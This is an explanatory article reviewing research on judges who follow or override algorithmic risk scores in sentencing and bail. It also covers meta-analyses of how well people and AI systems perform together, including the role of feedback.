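In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) compared offenders whose scores fell just on either side of the cut-off for recommending an alternative to jail or prison. Those who barely qualified were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter. The two groups were otherwise very similar, so the recommendation influenced judges. But judges followed it for fewer than half of all the offenders who received it.

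The economists then compared offenders eligible for scoring with others who were not, before and after scoring began. Judges had shifted punishment from low-risk to high-risk offenders, leaving the overall incarceration rate unchanged. There was no robust evidence that reoffending fell, as it should have if the scores had helped judges lock up the most dangerous people.

The judges' overrides were partly responsible. Young people reoffend more often, so the software gave them high scores, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency because they consider young people less to blame. After judges began receiving the scores, young offenders' chance of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points relative to older offenders, and their sentences lengthened by 12 percent. If judges had followed every recommendation, the increases would have been 15 points and 53 percent.

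That leniency looks like a mistake if the only measure is reoffending, but it may not if the judge also aims to give people the punishment they deserve, which sentencing law allows. In the published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) concluded that strictly following the scores would have reduced incarceration overall but increased sentences for young people. A judge could reasonably object to that trade-off even if she accepted every score as accurate.

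Other uses of discretion are harder to defend. In the courts where the recommendations had the most influence, racial disparities increased, partly because judges treated high-scoring white defendants more leniently than Black defendants with the same scores. The software's scores also gave judges limited information. Even the score that the economists built to try to improve on them explained less than 3 percent of the variation in reoffending.

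### Judges who beat the algorithm

Bail is a better test of judges' predictions because the law gives them a narrower task. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies a large mid-Atlantic city where judges could consider only the risk that a defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again before the case ended. The judges received a report with two risk scores from 1 to 6 and a recommendation to release or detain.

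A judge may override the software simply because she wants to release more people, which doesn't show how well she predicts misconduct. The economists therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 70 of 100 defendants, and 14 of them miss court or are arrested. If only 12 of the 70 defendants with the lowest risk scores would have done so, her choices added two cases of misconduct.

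Nobody can observe what the detained defendants would have done if released. But the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges released far more people than others. The economists used the records of the more lenient judges to estimate how defendants with similar scores would have behaved if every judge had released them.

One study found that judges' overrides of an algorithm increased misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15 percent. Around 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10 percent did better. Nearly 70 percent did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random.

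The best judges overrode the software about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They seem to have differed in how they used information the software lacked. In a survey, the best judges attached more importance to mental health, drug use and a defendant's finances, while the weaker judges attached more to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges were also much more likely to have worked in law enforcement, and more likely to detain low-risk people after hearing that a different defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime.

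Stevenson and Doleac had warned that judges might be reluctant to jail young people even at the bail stage, where only risk is supposed to count, so some apparent errors might be acts of mercy. Angelova and colleagues found similar results for defendants of different ages, races and levels of education, and when they counted only missed court dates or only new arrests. Mercy towards the young therefore probably doesn't explain the whole gap. This doesn't rule out sympathy over something the records omit, such as the threat to a defendant's job, though the law did not allow judges to release people for that reason alone.

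For most of these judges, overrides made the legally relevant result worse. A ban on overrides would reduce misconduct on average but also stop the best judges from correcting the software. A court could avoid that by restricting only judges with poor records, but it would need enough cases to tell skill from luck.

### Does the pattern hold for newer AI?

Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 review combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences in standard deviations to compare tasks with different scoring systems. People working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

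The average combines gains and losses. People and AI together beat either alone by 0.46 when the people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. In more than 95 percent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so most of these losses involved people failing to follow good advice or following advice when they shouldn't have.

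Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI, which writes text or makes images, using almost entirely different studies.

| | 2024 review | 2026 review |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI, compared with people alone | 0.64 better | 0.53 better |
| People with AI, compared with the better of the two | 0.23 worse | 0.35 worse |
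| 95 percent interval for the second comparison | 0.07 to 0.39 worse | 0.18 to 0.52 worse |

The pattern therefore holds for newer systems. The shortfall looks larger in the new review, but the intervals overlap, so the difference may be due to chance. Only 171 of the new review's 1,955 results included the AI working alone. When the researchers removed unusual experiments, the shortfall shrank to 0.20.

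Both reviews set a demanding standard because they pick the better performer, the person or the AI, after the results are in. An employer often doesn't know in advance which will do better. Chance also affects which one comes out ahead, so the comparison slightly overstates how good the winner is.

AI agents found the studies and extracted the numbers for the new review, and people checked only 30 papers at each stage. The review also included only peer-reviewed work, so many of its experiments probably tested models older than those now in use. As models improve, AI alone will more often outperform people alone, and the 2024 review found that human involvement did the most harm in those cases.

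People may do better if they can learn when the AI is wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 review and found that most experiments never told participants whether their decisions had turned out well. People and AI together did somewhat better in the experiments that did. Explanations from the AI were associated with gains when participants also received this feedback, and with losses when they did not. An explanation can sound convincing even when the answer is wrong, and feedback gives people a way to tell whether it was right.

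Feedback also shows people the software's mistakes, and seeing those mistakes drove Dietvorst and colleagues' participants away from it. Feedback may help if people see enough results to learn where the mistakes occur, but seeing fewer may only make them lose confidence. The reanalysis compared different experiments, so the better results in those with feedback could have another cause. A firmer test would assign feedback at random and count how many of the AI's errors people corrected and how many new errors they introduced.
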